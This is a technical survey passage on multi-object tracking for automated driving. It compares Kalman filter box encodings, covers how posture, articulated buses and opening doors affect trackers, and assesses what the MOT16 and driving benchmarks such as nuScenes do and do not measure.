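The Kalman filter in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* stores a box's area and a fixed ratio of width to height. Wojke and colleagues' filter in Deep SORT stores the ratio and the height, each with a rate of change. The filter from Aharon's team stores the width and height directly, also with rates of change.

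The choice affects how the filter predicts a pedestrian's box during a stride. Suppose a box 1.7 metres tall has just widened from 0.6 to 0.7 metres and will be 0.8 metres wide in the next frame. Its area is growing by 0.17 square metres per frame, so SORT predicts an area of 1.36 square metres. But SORT keeps the ratio of width to height at 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.41, so its predicted box is 0.75 metres wide and 1.82 metres tall, which is too narrow and too tall. A filter that stores width and height instead correctly predicts 0.8 by 1.7 metres.

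Storing ratio and height would also give the right answer here if the measurements were perfect. With noisy measurements, the width is the product of two uncertain estimates. Aharon and colleagues show examples in which the box from such a filter cuts through a person's legs, while the box from a width-and-height filter fits. Their change raised HOTA on MOT17 only from 67.88 to 68.12, however. They also altered the filter's noise settings to suit the new encoding, and they say the reason for the improvement is unclear to them.

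Yang and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, compared the three encodings in their controlled tests. The table shows HOTA:

| Box shape stored as | MOT17 | MOT20 | DanceTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area and ratio | 63.91 | 66.40 | 53.26 |
| Ratio and height | 64.33 | 66.38 | 47.95 |
| Width and height | 65.07 | 67.33 | 55.71 |

Encoding width and height performed best on all three datasets. The gap between the best and worst encodings was 1.16 points on MOT17 and 7.76 on DanceTrack.

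### How much of the DanceTrack gap is due to deformation?

The larger gap may not be due to deformation alone, although dancers change shape more than pedestrians do. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) chose the 100 videos in *DanceTrack* for several difficulties at once. The dancers show what the paper calls "extreme articulation", but they also wear similar clothes, move irregularly, and often cross in front of one another.

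Similar clothing cannot have caused the gap in the comparison of encodings, because the trackers did not use appearance. All three received boxes from the same detector and stored the box's centre in the same way, but the detection part of HOTA on DanceTrack was 79.9 with width and height and 71.7 with ratio and height. MOTA, which accepts a looser fit, differed much less, at 91.5 and 89.2. The tracker using ratio and height was evidently still placing boxes around the right people, but the boxes fitted badly. This would be expected if the stored ratio lags behind the change in shape when a dancer throws out her arms.

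An experiment in which Sun and colleagues gave trackers perfect, hand-drawn boxes to link supports the same conclusion. When the tracker linked the boxes by IoU alone, the detection score was 98.9 on both MOT17 and DanceTrack. Adding a Kalman filter lowered it to 97.1 on MOT17 and 87.9 on DanceTrack. Since the input boxes were perfect, the filter must have caused the loss.

Neither result distinguishes errors in a box's shape from errors in its position. A dancer who suddenly reverses direction leaves the predicted box in the wrong place, which lowers the detection score just as a badly shaped box does. Occlusion is involved too, and Li and colleagues improved tracking on DanceTrack by handling occlusion alone. Different noise settings may also cause part of the gap between encodings. Sun's team found that a person's boxes in successive frames overlap about as much on DanceTrack as on MOT17,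 so the dancers' boxes do not change much faster on average, but they seem to change less predictably.

The results therefore suggest that how a tracker stores box shape matters more for dancers than for people walking along a street. They do not show how many points trackers lose because of deformation. Measuring that would require sorting tracking errors by how quickly each person's pose was changing, as others have sorted them by visibility. For ordinary walking, the gap of about one point on MOT17 is probably the better guide.

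DanceTrack also shows that a detector trained on unusual poses can handle them. ByteTrack's MOTA, which depends mostly on detection, was higher on DanceTrack than on MOT17 (89.6 versus 80.3), but its HOTA was lower (47.7 versus 63.1) because association was the weak point. This is unusual, since *Beyond the Survey* found across six datasets that better detectors improved tracking by more than 10%, while better association improved it by less than 5%.

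### People who crouch, fall or use a wheelchair

A change of posture can affect the detector, the motion model and the appearance match at the same time. If a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall crouches to 1.0 metre while 20 metres from the car, a camera system that estimates distance from the height of the bounding box will place her 34 metres away. The tracker may then estimate that she is moving rapidly away from the car.

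A fall changes the box even more. A standing person's box might be 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 tall, while the same person lying across the camera's view would have a box 1.7 metres wide and 0.5 tall. If the boxes are centred on the same vertical line, they share 0.25 square metres of a combined 1.45, giving an IoU of 0.17, which is below BoT-SORT's limit of 0.2. The area stays the same, but the ratio of width to height, which SORT holds fixed, rises from 0.29 to 3.4. A fall takes many frames, so the filter can follow it in small steps as long as the detector keeps finding the person. If the detector loses the person halfway down, the tracker will probably assign a new identity.

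Comparing appearance is unlikely to restore the match. Yang's team resized every cropped person to 128 by 348 pixels before computing an embedding. That shape suits someone standing, but the resizing stretches the lying person about nine times as much vertically as horizontally.

Few datasets test detectors on such postures. MOT16 does not score people who stay seated or lying down, although someone who squats briefly still counts as a pedestrian. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) describes an orchard dataset that includes falling and lying poses, using a mannequin in place of a person for safety. These poses make up about a sixth of the apple-orchard data and a seventeenth of the orange-orchard data. The effects of posture and occlusion are hard to separate in this dataset because grass and weeds partly hid the figures on the ground. The same difficulty would arise on a road if a parked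 car or a kerb hid part of someone who had fallen.

For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walking frames and canes in a Montréal car park, then trained seven detectors to distinguish nine categories of people. One detector, YOLOX, had an average precision of 72.2 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without a mobility aid and only 8.8 for cane users. Canes are thin, and the detectors often confused cane users with ordinary pedestrians. That mistake lowers the score heavily but may matter little for driving, since a car should brake for either.

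A seated posture is evidently not hard to detect once the training data includes it. The experiment does not show how well a detector trained on ordinary street scenes would recognise a wheelchair user. The volunteers were also students who did not normally use mobility aids, and the camera was mounted four metres up a pole. Other datasets are often even less like traffic scenes. For example, *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 17,000 images recorded in hospitals and other indoor settings.

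Tracking was much less reliable than the detection results for wheelchair users might suggest. In one PMMA test video with 35 true identities, ByteTrack assigned 451 identities to YOLOX's detections. Confusion between categories may be one cause, because a tracker that links only detections of the same class will start a new track whenever a person's label changes, for example from "cane user" to "pedestrian".

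Detectors miss children more often than adults, and the main reason seems to be children's smaller size. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) reports an average difference of 20.14% between the miss rates for children and adults. Children had significantly higher miss rates in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and detector. Their bounding boxes were smaller than those of adults, and undetected pedestrians in general also had smaller boxes. These results don't show whether children's proportions or posture also contribute.

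### Cars that turn, buses that bend and doors that open

When a car turns, the part of it that a sensor can measure changes, even though the car keeps its shape. If the car ahead faces directly away, lidar returns come mostly from its rear. As it turns, its side comes into view and the measured length grows from almost nothing to perhaps 4.5 metres, so the centre of the measured part moves forward by 2.25 metres relative to the car. If this takes 1.5 seconds, a tracker that follows that centre will overestimate the car's speed by 1.5 m/s.

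One solution is to follow a point that the sensor can measure. The tracker in *Deconvolutional Networks for Point-Cloud Vehicle Detection and Tracking in Driving Scenarios* (2018) follows the nearest visible corner and switches to another when that one goes out of sight. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a box with nine possible reference points: its four corners, four sides and centre. Predicting full boxes also helps, as it does with half-hidden pedestrians. Changes of viewpoint do more harm to appearance matching, since an embedding of a car's rear may have little in common with one of its side.

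An articulated bus changes shape when it turns, so no single rectangle always fits it well. If a bus has two sections, each 9 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and is bent by 45 degrees at the hinge, a box aligned with the front section must be about 16.2 metres long and 8.5 metres wide to contain the whole bus. The bus fills only about a third of that box, so the rest may cover a free lane. If the tracker instead keeps the 18-by-2.5-metre box that fitted the straight bus, the rear corner will stick out about 6 metres to the side.

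The motion model also fails when an articulated bus bends, because its two sections point in different directions and a single box has only one heading. A forecast based on the front section can be badly wrong about where the rear will go, an error relevant to a Cruise robotaxi's 2023 collision with an articulated bus.

Giving each section of an articulated bus its own box, as annotators of the nuScenes driving dataset do, solves the problem of fit. The tracker also needs to model the sections as joined, since the rear one will follow the front one round the corner. The standard nuScenes detection test puts articulated and rigid buses in one class, so its bus score does not measure how well a detector handles bent buses.

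There is little direct evidence on tracking articulated vehicles. *LADAR-Based Vehicle Tracking and Trajectory Estimation for Urban Driving* (2017) describes a laser-based tracker that estimates a vehicle's shape together with its motion, but leaves vehicles with trailers to future work. *Mind the Hitch* (2026) presents recordings of a tractor and trailer at junctions, U-turns and roundabouts, but uses them to estimate where the cameras on the truck's own trailer are pointing as it swings, not to detect other vehicles' trailers.

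An opening door causes a smaller version of the same problem. If a door extends 0.9 metres from a parked car 1.8 metres wide, a box around both is 2.7 metres wide, and its centre is 0.45 metres closer to passing traffic than the centre of the car alone. If the door opens in half a second, the tracker may briefly report that the parked car is moving sideways at 0.9 m/s. A box that leaves out the door avoids this false motion but omits an obstacle that the planner needs to account for.

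### Detectors that allow for changing shape

The deformable part model was a leading method for detecting people before neural networks became dominant. It combines a template for the whole body with smaller templates for its parts. Each part can shift from its usual place, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. If a leg template scores 3 at a point ten pixels from its usual place, and the penalty is 0.01 per squared pixel, the leg adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the person's total score. Milan and colleagues supplied detections from such a model with MOT16 because it found people better than R-CNN, an early neural-network detector, used without further training.

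Some neural networks learn a similar flexibility. An ordinary convolution combines features from a fixed grid of points. A deformable convolution also predicts how far to move each point, so it can follow an outstretched arm. Deformable DETR applies the same idea to the points where each query samples the image. On PMMA, its average precision was 47.4, compared with 30.4 for the original DETR. But Deformable DETR also combines features at several scales, which helps with small objects, on which the original DETR scored zero. The gain is therefore weak evidence that flexible sampling helps with posture, especially since YOLOX scored 49.5 without flexible sampling.

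Sun and colleagues tested whether a tracker benefits from more detail than a box provides. A mask marks which pixels belong to a person, and a pose estimate locates joints such as elbows and knees. Training their detector with masks from another dataset raised HOTA on DanceTrack from 36.9 to 38.1, and using masks to match people raised it to 39.2. Training with poses raised it from 36.9 to 40.6, but using the poses for matching added only 0.4. Most of the benefit from poses came from training, and the additional images of people may have contributed as much as the joint labels.

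### Filters that allow for changing shape

Another approach is to change how the tracker predicts a box's size. If a pedestrian disappears while her stride is widening, a filter that has estimated that her box widens by 0.1 metres per frame will make it half a metre wider after five frames. The tracker in *MapTrack* (2024) prevents this by storing width and height but not their rates of change. Fixing the size of lost objects did not improve results on MOT17 in Yang's tests, but on DanceTrack it raised HOTA from 57.56 to 58.12 when only the height was fixed and to 57.81 when both dimensions were fixed.

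MapTrack also gives a detection less weight when its box has changed shape sharply. This reduces the effect of a bad box, but a person crouching can cause the same change. Suppose a person crouches, and the predicted height is 1.7 metres but the detector measures 1.2. With a measurement weight of 0.6, the corrected height is 1.4 metres. Halving the weight gives 1.55 metres, so the track takes longer to reach the person's new height.

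A tracker can also use shape to choose between possible matches. Height-modulated IoU multiplies the ordinary IoU of two boxes by the fraction of their combined vertical span that both cover. A stride leaves this fraction at 1, so the score stays equal to the ordinary IoU, but when a person crouches from 1.7 metres to 1.0, the multiplication lowers the score from 0.59 to 0.35. In Yang's tests, height-modulated IoU raised HOTA on DanceTrack from 58.23 to 58.76 but lowered it on MOT17 from 68.61 to 67.61.

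Adding a bonus for boxes of similar shape worked better, raising HOTA on DanceTrack to 60.32 and on MOT17 to 68.76. But a bonus based on detection confidence raised the DanceTrack score almost as much, to 60.17, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from shape.

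## What does MOT16 reveal about these weaknesses, and what does it leave out?

Much of the tracking evidence so far comes from MOT16 and MOT17, two pedestrian benchmarks that use the same 14 videos. On these videos, trackers miss people far more often than they mistake one person for another, and they do worst with people who are partly hidden or small in the image. The videos provide much weaker evidence about lighting, and almost none about changes of shape.

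### The videos and their labels

Milan and colleagues released MOT16 so that researchers could compare trackers on the same footage. Its 14 videos, seven for training and seven for testing, last less than eight minutes in total and contain 292,733 boxes around pedestrians. The organisers keep the test labels private and score submitted results on their own server. They also supplied one set of detections so that differences in score would reflect the tracker and not the detector.

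| Test video | Camera | Viewpoint | Conditions | Share of true boxes | Supplied detections per 100 true boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT16-01 | Fixed | Medium | Cloudy | 3.5% | 59 |
| MOT16-03 | Fixed | High | Night | 57.3% | 82 |
| MOT16-06 | Moving | Medium | Sunny | 6.3% | 68 |
| MOT16-07 | Moving | Medium | Shadow | 9.0% | 69 |
| MOT16-08 | Fixed | Medium | Sunny | 9.2% | 60 |
| MOT16-12 | Moving | Medium | Indoor | 4.5% | 94 |
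| MOT16-14 | Moving | High | Sunny | 10.1% | 48 |

A medium viewpoint is at about the height of a pedestrian. The last column includes false alarms, so it only roughly indicates how many people the detector found.

Annotators start a person's track when about 10% of her becomes visible. They draw the box around her whole body, estimating the hidden parts, and continue the track through an occlusion for as long as they can tell where she is. Software then calculates the visibility ratio from the overlaps between boxes, assuming that the object whose box reaches lowest in the image is the nearest. The ratio is approximate because a box also contains some background. If a man's box covers 40% of the box of the woman behind him, her visibility ratio is 0.6, even if part of her is visible inside his box, beside his head.

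MOT16's labels contain errors. Dendorfer and colleagues describe how MOT17 corrected them, partly by adding pedestrians whom the first annotators had missed. In the video MOT16-08, the number of labeled people rose from 63 to 76 and the number of pedestrian boxes from 16,737 to 21,124. If a tracker found one of the missing people in the MOT16 version, the detection could be counted as a false alarm. The 4,387 boxes added to this video nearly equal the 4,949 false alarms that the best tracker of 2020 made on all seven MOT16 test videos, so some of those false alarms may have been real people.

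### Recalculating a 2016 score

One of the baselines that Milan and colleagues tested was TBD, a tracker from research on traffic scenes. It joins overlapping detections of similar appearance into short tracks, then links these across gaps of up to 20 frames. On the test videos, which contain 182,326 true boxes, it made 112,587 misses, 5,804 false alarms and 2,418 identity switches:

MOTA = 1 − (112,587 + 5,804 + 2,418) / 182,326 = 1 − 120,809 / 182,326 = 33.7%

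Misses made up 93% of TBD's errors, false alarms 5% and identity switches 2%. It found only 38% of the true boxes. Without any identity switches, its MOTA would have risen only to 35.1%.

These figures suggest that detection is the main weakness, but the 93% overstates this. Suppose a pedestrian walks behind a kiosk for three seconds in a 30-frame-per-second video, and the tracker gives her a new ID when she reappears. That counts as 90 misses and one identity switch. No detector working on single frames could have found her behind the kiosk, but a tracker might have avoided all 91 errors by predicting her position.

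The supplied detections give more direct evidence. In *Tracking the Trackers*, Leal-Taixé, Milan and colleagues (2017) found that 18% of the labelled people had no matching detection in any frame. A tracker that only links detections can never recover these people. Discarding the 10% of detections with the lowest confidence raised that share to 55%, which helps explain why later trackers gained so much from keeping low-confidence detections.

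Comparing TBD with another baseline, CEM, shows how MOTA hides identity errors. CEM made 642 identity switches, about a quarter as many as TBD, yet its MOTA was slightly lower, at 33.2%, because its 1,735 extra misses and 1,033 extra false alarms outweighed the 1,776 switches it avoided. TBD switched identity once for every 29 boxes it found, or about once per second of successful tracking at 30 frames per second, while CEM did so once for every 106 boxes. Short-term forecasting needs an unbroken recent track, so CEM's output might well have been more useful for it despite the lower score.

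Leal-Taixé and colleagues defend MOTA with an experiment in which 500 people watched the results of two trackers side by side and chose the better one. The viewers agreed with MOTA more often than with any other measure, and identity switches hardly affected their choices. When two trackers differed by five points of MOTA or less, the votes split almost evenly. But an identity switch appeared only as a change in a box's colour, which is easy to overlook in a crowd. Switches would affect a forecasting system much more if it lost its velocity estimate at each one.

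### What submitted trackers got wrong

By March 2017, researchers had published results for 16 trackers that used the supplied MOT16 detections. Leal-Taixé and colleagues compared the trackers' errors with those of the detector alone. Most trackers removed many of the detector's false alarms but hardly reduced its misses, and many increased the misses by 20% to 30%. These results contradict the common idea that trackers help mainly by filling the gaps between detections.

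The same analysis tested whether different trackers fail in different places. It divided the videos into overlapping 50-frame segments and chose the best of the three leading trackers for each one. Even this ideal choice raised MOTA only from 46.4% to 48.3%, so the trackers must have failed largely on the same parts of the videos. This is what one would expect if the detections they shared were limiting their performance.

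The hardest MOT16 segments resembled driving scenes. The camera was moving and few people were in view, so a handful of false tracks was enough to lower MOTA sharply. An emptier street is therefore not always easier to handle.

Dendorfer and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2020 with 74 trackers on MOT16. The table compares TBD with the leading trackers from the two analyses.

| Tracker | Misses | False alarms | Identity switches | Misses as a share of errors | MOTA |
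|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBD (2016 baseline) | 112,587 | 5,804 | 2,418 | 93% | 33.7% |
| NOMT (best in March 2017) | 87,565 | 9,753 | 359 | 90% | 46.4% |
| MPNTrack (best in April 2020) | 70,252 | 4,949 | 354 | 93% | 58.6% |

MPNTrack made 85% fewer identity switches than TBD but only 38% fewer misses. It still missed more than a third of the true boxes.

According to Dendorfer and colleagues, misses began to fall sharply only in 2018, when trackers started to use the image again instead of relying entirely on the supplied boxes. Tracktor, for example, places a person's previous box on the new frame and uses the box-refining part of a neural detector to adjust it to her current position. This can find a visible person whom the supplied detector missed, but it fails once she is completely hidden, because the network has nothing to adjust the box to. Dendorfer and colleagues concluded that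 long occlusions were the next problem to solve.

### Errors by visibility, size and length of gap

The 2017 and 2020 analyses did not sort errors by visibility, but other researchers have done so on the training videos, whose labels are public. *Multiple Object Tracking by Flowing and Fusing* (2020) reports that the share of people correctly tracked on MOT17 rose with their visibility ratio up to about 0.8, then levelled off.

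Among people with a visibility ratio above 0.8, the share correctly tracked also rose with their height in the image, and nearly all those 150 pixels tall were tracked correctly. With the 1,000-pixel focal length used in earlier examples, a 1.7-metre adult appears 150 pixels tall at about 11 metres. Beyond that distance, the trackers of 2020 could lose the person even when nothing blocked the view, although a longer lens or a better detector would extend the range.

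*Tracking without bells and whistles* (2019), which introduced Tracktor, similarly found that many people whom trackers lost were visible but small. It also compared how trackers performed when a person went undetected for different lengths of time. Even with better detections, neither Tracktor nor a rival, MOTDT17, coped well with long gaps. Trackers that process a whole recording at once gained most from the better detections.

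A detector can lose someone in plain view as well as behind an obstacle, so a gap in detections does not always mean an occlusion. The test therefore does not show how recall falls with each extra second behind an obstacle. A researcher could estimate this from the training labels by grouping consecutive frames with a low visibility ratio, but most of these videos last between 15 and 35 seconds, so few are long enough to contain many long occlusions.

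### Where scores stand now

Scores rose again when researchers replaced the supplied detections with detections from their own newer detectors. In April 2020, the best tracker using the supplied detections had a MOTA of 58.9% and an IDF1 of 61.8% on MOT17. By 2022, ByteTrack had reached a MOTA of 80.3% and an IDF1 of 77.3%, according to *AnimalTrack* (2022). Progress has since slowed. Li and colleagues' occlusion-aware version of SORT, published in 2026, beat ByteTrack on the same test videos by only 1.8 points of IDF1 and about one point of HOTA, and its MOTA was 0.7 points lower.

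Yang and colleagues obtained higher scores in 2026, including a HOTA of 69.4, but these are not comparable with test results because they come from three training videos set aside for validation. Their experiments are more useful for separating the effects of detection and association. SORT with a modern detector already had a MOTA of 78.7% on these videos, and all the later improvements to the tracker added only 2.4 points of MOTA but 9.3 points of IDF1.

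In Dendorfer and colleagues' 2020 table, SORT with the supplied detections had a MOTA of 43.1% on the MOT17 test videos. The change of videos may explain part of the 36-point difference, but the detector probably explains most of it. This supports the conclusion from the 2016 baseline that better detection was the fastest way to raise MOTA.

A tracker that ranks high on one score may rank much lower on another. In the 2020 table for MOT17, a tracker called SAS_MOT17 ranked 34th of 40 by MOTA but third by IDF1. *Local Metrics for Multi-Object Tracking* (2021) lists another tracker, MAT, as 25th by MOTA but second by a measure that compares whole tracks. A team choosing a tracker for a car would therefore need to decide which errors matter most before consulting the leaderboard.

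### Long occlusions and new identities

MOT16 is better suited to studying occlusion than lighting or deformation, because every box has a visibility ratio. It is less suitable for long occlusions, because annotators give a person a new identity if she was hidden for so long that they can't tell what path she took. Someone who leaves the picture and comes back always gets a new identity.

These rules can penalise a tracker for recognising someone correctly. Suppose a woman is visible for 100 frames, disappears for a long time, and then reappears for another 100 frames, in which the annotations give her a new label. Two trackers draw perfect boxes around her throughout, but one recognises her when she returns and keeps its original number, while the other gives her a new number.

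| Tracker | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises her | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Forgets her | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first tracker gives the person one track, but she has two labelled identities. IDF1 can match that track to only one of them, so half of the track's boxes count as wrong. Both trackers have the same MOTA because the track number never changes within a labelled identity.

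The rules probably also favour trackers that assume constant velocity. Annotators were told to judge whether a hidden person's path was clear by "simple reasoning", such as assuming constant velocity. A woman who walks steadily behind a van is therefore likely to keep her identity in the annotations, while one who stops or turns round there is more likely to receive a new one. A Kalman filter with constant velocity tends to succeed in the first case and fail in the second, but the benchmark may not count the second failure as an error.

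Even the number of identities is uncertain. Milan and colleagues counted 230 people in MOT16-14, while Dendorfer and colleagues counted 164 with the same number of boxes. Annotators may have later joined tracks that they had first treated as different people.

Leal-Taixé and colleagues note that MOT16's labels include fully occluded people, which lowers the recall of any detector. This is partly an advantage for driving, since the planner still has to account for a pedestrian behind a van. But the total number of misses combines cases where the detector overlooked someone in plain view with cases where the tracker failed to estimate the position of someone fully hidden.

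### One night video with most of the boxes

MOT16 labels lighting only once per video, and its test set has one night video, MOT16-03. A fixed camera filmed it from a high position, and it shows about 70 pedestrians per frame. Any difference between its results and those of the daytime videos could come from the light, the viewpoint, the crowd or the lack of camera motion.

In the supplied detections, the night video MOT16-03 has 82 boxes per 100 true boxes, more than any of the five outdoor daytime videos. A steadier camera, larger figures or extra false alarms are more plausible explanations than darkness, but one video can't show which is right. Paired recordings, or the artificially darkened copies of MOT17 that Zhao and colleagues made, avoid this problem.

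The training set has two night videos, one from a high fixed camera and the other, MOT16-10, from a moving camera at pedestrian height. MOT16-10 is the closest in the benchmark to what a car sees at night, but it lasts 22 seconds and there is no daytime recording of the same scene to compare it with. The sunny videos may contain hard shadows and overexposed areas, but they aren't labelled to show where these occur or when the light changes. The benchmark therefore can't be used to measure how long a tracker takes to recover from a sudden change in light, such as at a tunnel exit.

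MOT16-03 also dominates the overall score, because the organisers add up the errors from all the test videos before calculating MOTA. Finding an extra 10% of the true boxes in MOT16-03 would raise the overall MOTA by 5.7 points. The same improvement in MOT16-12, filmed indoors with a moving camera, would raise it by less than half a point. Four of the seven test videos come from moving cameras, but they contain only 30% of the true boxes. A tracker could therefore climb the leaderboard by improving mainly on footage from a high fixed camera, even though cars don't have that view.

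### Unscored postures, cyclists and vehicles

MOT16's score excludes the 27,966 boxes that annotators drew around people who stayed seated or lying down. If a tracker's box overlaps one of these by more than half, the evaluation discards the tracker's box, so finding or missing the person does not affect the score. This is fair to trackers that rely on motion, but it means MOT16 can't show whether a detector would find someone who has fallen in the road.

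MOT16 includes people who squat briefly, but its labels don't record posture, so researchers can't separate frames that show squatting from the rest without adding their own labels.

A walking stride does affect the results, but it barely changes MOTA. In the earlier example of a widening stride, the old box had an IoU of 0.56 with the new one. A tracker that reported the old box would be counted as fully correct under MOTA, because the IoU exceeds 0.5, but would match at only 11 of HOTA's 19 thresholds. This is one reason differences between ways of storing a box's shape show up more clearly in HOTA.

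Annotators drew boxes around cyclists, as they did around seated people, but the evaluation ignores both. It also ignores vehicles, whose boxes serve mainly to calculate how much of each pedestrian is hidden. Annotators labelled parked cars only if they hid someone from view. MOT16 results therefore provide no evidence about how well a system tracks cars, buses or bicycles.

### Validating on familiar people

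MOT16's test labels are private, so researchers must choose their settings using the training videos. They usually train on the first half of each video and validate on the second half, which makes the validation too easy.

MOT17-04 is a 35-second sequence from a fixed camera, so its two halves share the same street, the same lighting and many of the same people. A detector trained on the first half may have learned that a particular sign is not a person, and an appearance network may have learned to distinguish two particular coats. Neither skill will help on another street, so testing on the second half will tend to overestimate how well a tracker would work on the road.

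Yang and colleagues split MOT17 by video, training on MOT17-02, 11 and 13 and validating on MOT17-04, 05 and 09. But MOT17-04 contains 80% of the pedestrian boxes in the validation videos, so it probably dominates the validation scores. Neither set includes MOT17-10, the only night video from a moving camera. The small gains they report on MOT17 may largely reflect how trackers handle one crowded street seen from above.

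The private test set is an incomplete safeguard. The organisers allow at most four submissions per tracker, at least 72 hours apart, but researchers had tested 1,017 methods on MOT16 by 2020. With so many attempts on the same seven videos, luck probably explains some of the differences near the top. Dendorfer and colleagues also describe a method, HCC, that learned people's appearance from the test videos, using tracks it had produced without any labels. A car's tracker can't train this way on a street before the car first drives down it.

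### Which results apply to driving?

MOT16 is most reliable for showing what causes errors. Trackers lose people more often when less of them is visible, when they are small in the image, and when they go undetected for a long time. These effects come from how the software works and do not depend on a particular street. KITTI and CityPersons show the same effect of occlusion in images taken from cars.

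MOT16 scores do not give an error rate for a car. A MOTA of 80% means there were a fifth as many errors as true boxes, but the metric gives someone at the back of a crowd the same weight as someone stepping out ten metres ahead. Many of the errors may involve people who would never come near the vehicle's path. A car may also have lidar or radar and can measure its own motion, and this information is not available to trackers on this benchmark. But a high score is no evidence of safety around cyclists, on unlit roads or near someone lying on the ground.

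A high rank does not mean a tracker could run in a car. MPNTrack, the leader in 2020, used later frames to decide what had happened in earlier ones. Tracktor++v2, the best frame-by-frame tracker in the same table, scored 2.4 points lower in MOTA and 6.8 points lower in IDF1. According to their developers, most of the submitted trackers also ran well below 25 frames per second, with an average of about five. At five frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 2.8 metres between updates.

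## What do driving datasets show that MOT16 cannot?

Driving datasets record traffic from a moving vehicle, usually with lidar as well as cameras. Several score tracking in metres on the road instead of pixels in the image. They also cover vehicles and cyclists, which MOT16 leaves out. On nuScenes, one of the most widely used, current trackers follow cars and pedestrians well but do much worse with bicycles and classes missing from their training data. Scores also fall steeply on newer recordings with faster traffic and worse weather.

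### What each dataset records

KITTI is the oldest of these datasets, and its tracking benchmark has 21 training videos and 29 test videos. Annotators labelled eight classes, but KITTI's *Object Tracking Evaluation (2D bounding-boxes)* scores only cars and pedestrians because the other classes have too few examples. They first drew 3D boxes of fixed size in the lidar data. These boxes often fitted pedestrians badly, probably in part because a person's outline changes while walking, so other workers marked the left and right edges of each object in the image.

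nuScenes contains 1,000 recordings of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with labels for two frames per second. Caesar (2020), in *nuScenes*, explains that the team labelled 23 classes, then merged similar ones and dropped rare ones to leave ten for detection. For tracking, they also dropped three classes that rarely move. The seven that remain are cars, trucks, buses, trailers, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians.

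The Waymo Open Dataset has 1,150 recordings, each 20 seconds long, and three classes of moving objects: vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's *3D Tracking* sets an object's difficulty mainly by its number of lidar points. More than five points usually puts it in Level 1, and one to five puts it in Level 2. Distance and occlusion both reduce the number of points, so these levels can't show whether distance or occlusion caused an error. Waymo's *2D Tracking* scores boxes in the camera images separately.

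BDD100K comes from cameras behind the windscreens of ordinary cars. It has no lidar, but its labels record whether each object is occluded and whether the video was filmed by day, at night, or at dawn or dusk. The time-of-day labels make it useful for studying lighting in the image, though its day and night videos show different streets.

The MAN TruckScenes dataset was recorded from trucks, and half of its labelled objects are more than 75 metres away. Xu, Hedemalm and colleagues (2026) published the first tracking results on it in *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions*. They note that 40% of the objects move faster than 20 m/s (72 km/h) and that 39% are less than 41% visible.

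UA-DETRAC is a traffic-monitoring benchmark rather than a driving dataset. Fixed cameras above roads in Beijing and Tianjin filmed its 100 videos, which have labels for occlusion and for cloudy, sunny, rainy and night conditions. It can show how these conditions affect vehicle tracking, but it has no pedestrian labels and no footage from a moving car.

| Dataset | Sensors | Classes scored in tracking | Occlusion labels | Lighting labels | Tracking scored in |
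|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Stereo cameras, lidar | 2 | Levels judged by eye | None; daytime only | Image |
| nuScenes | 6 cameras, lidar, radar | 7 | Four visibility bands | Night noted in descriptions | 3D |
| Waymo | Cameras, several lidars | 3 | None; counts lidar points | Time of day | 3D and image |
| BDD100K | 1 camera | 8 | Occluded or not | Time of day | Image |
| TruckScenes | 4 cameras, 6 lidars, 6 radars | 7 | Visibility | Dark, twilight, glare, illuminated | 3D |
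| UA-DETRAC | 1 fixed camera | Vehicles only | Degree of occlusion | Night, sunny, cloudy, rainy | Image |

### How 3D positions separate overlapping objects

Suppose two adults of the same size stand in line with a car's camera, one 15 metres away and the other 18. The farther person's box lies inside the nearer person's box and is 15/18 as wide and as tall, so their IoU is (15/18)² = 0.69. Non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5 would delete one of the boxes. But the people are three metres apart on the road, so their 3D boxes don't overlap. A tracker that matches positions on the ground is therefore unlikely to confuse them.

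This only helps if the sensors have measured both people, and the nearer adult may hide the other from the lidar as well as the camera. A camera-only system must estimate distance, and a 10% error at 30 metres is three metres, as large as the gap between the two people in the example.

Lidar measures distance accurately, but its points get farther apart as distance increases. Suppose a sensor's beams are 1.3 degrees apart vertically and it takes a measurement every third of a degree as it turns. An adult 0.6 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall returns about 77 points at 10 metres, 19 at 20 metres and 5 at 40 metres. If a parked car hides half of the adult at 40 metres, two or three points remain. The detector then has little to distinguish the person from a post, and a small change in which points return can shift the estimated position enough to distort the velocity estimate.

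### How AMOTA works

Ordinary MOTA depends on the confidence cut-off, which trades misses against false alarms. The main nuScenes score, average multi-object tracking accuracy (AMOTA), therefore combines results from many cut-offs, each chosen so that the tracker finds a certain share of the true boxes. This share is the recall, r. If P is the number of true boxes, the score at each recall level is:

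MOTAR = 1 − (identity switches + false alarms + misses − (1 − r) × P) / (r × P)

The evaluation replaces negative values with zero. AMOTA is the average of MOTAR over the recall levels, and the overall figure is the unweighted average across the seven classes.

The term (1 − r) × P removes the misses that any tracker must have at that recall. Suppose there are 1,000 true pedestrian boxes and the tracker finds half of them at the cut-off, with 40 false alarms and 10 identity switches. Ordinary MOTA is 1 − 550/1,000 = 0.45, but MOTAR is 1 − 50/500 = 0.90.

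Misses still lower AMOTA because a recall level that the tracker never reaches scores zero. If MOTAR averages 0.9 up to a recall of 0.8 and the tracker can't find any more people, AMOTA is about 0.72. A better detector can raise AMOTA even if the tracker links boxes in the same way.

Not every paper uses the same version of AMOTA. *NOVA* (2026), which presents a tracker for classes outside its training labels, reports an AMOTA of −141.78 on one dataset, a score that would be impossible if negative values were set to zero.

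### Current scores for cars and pedestrians

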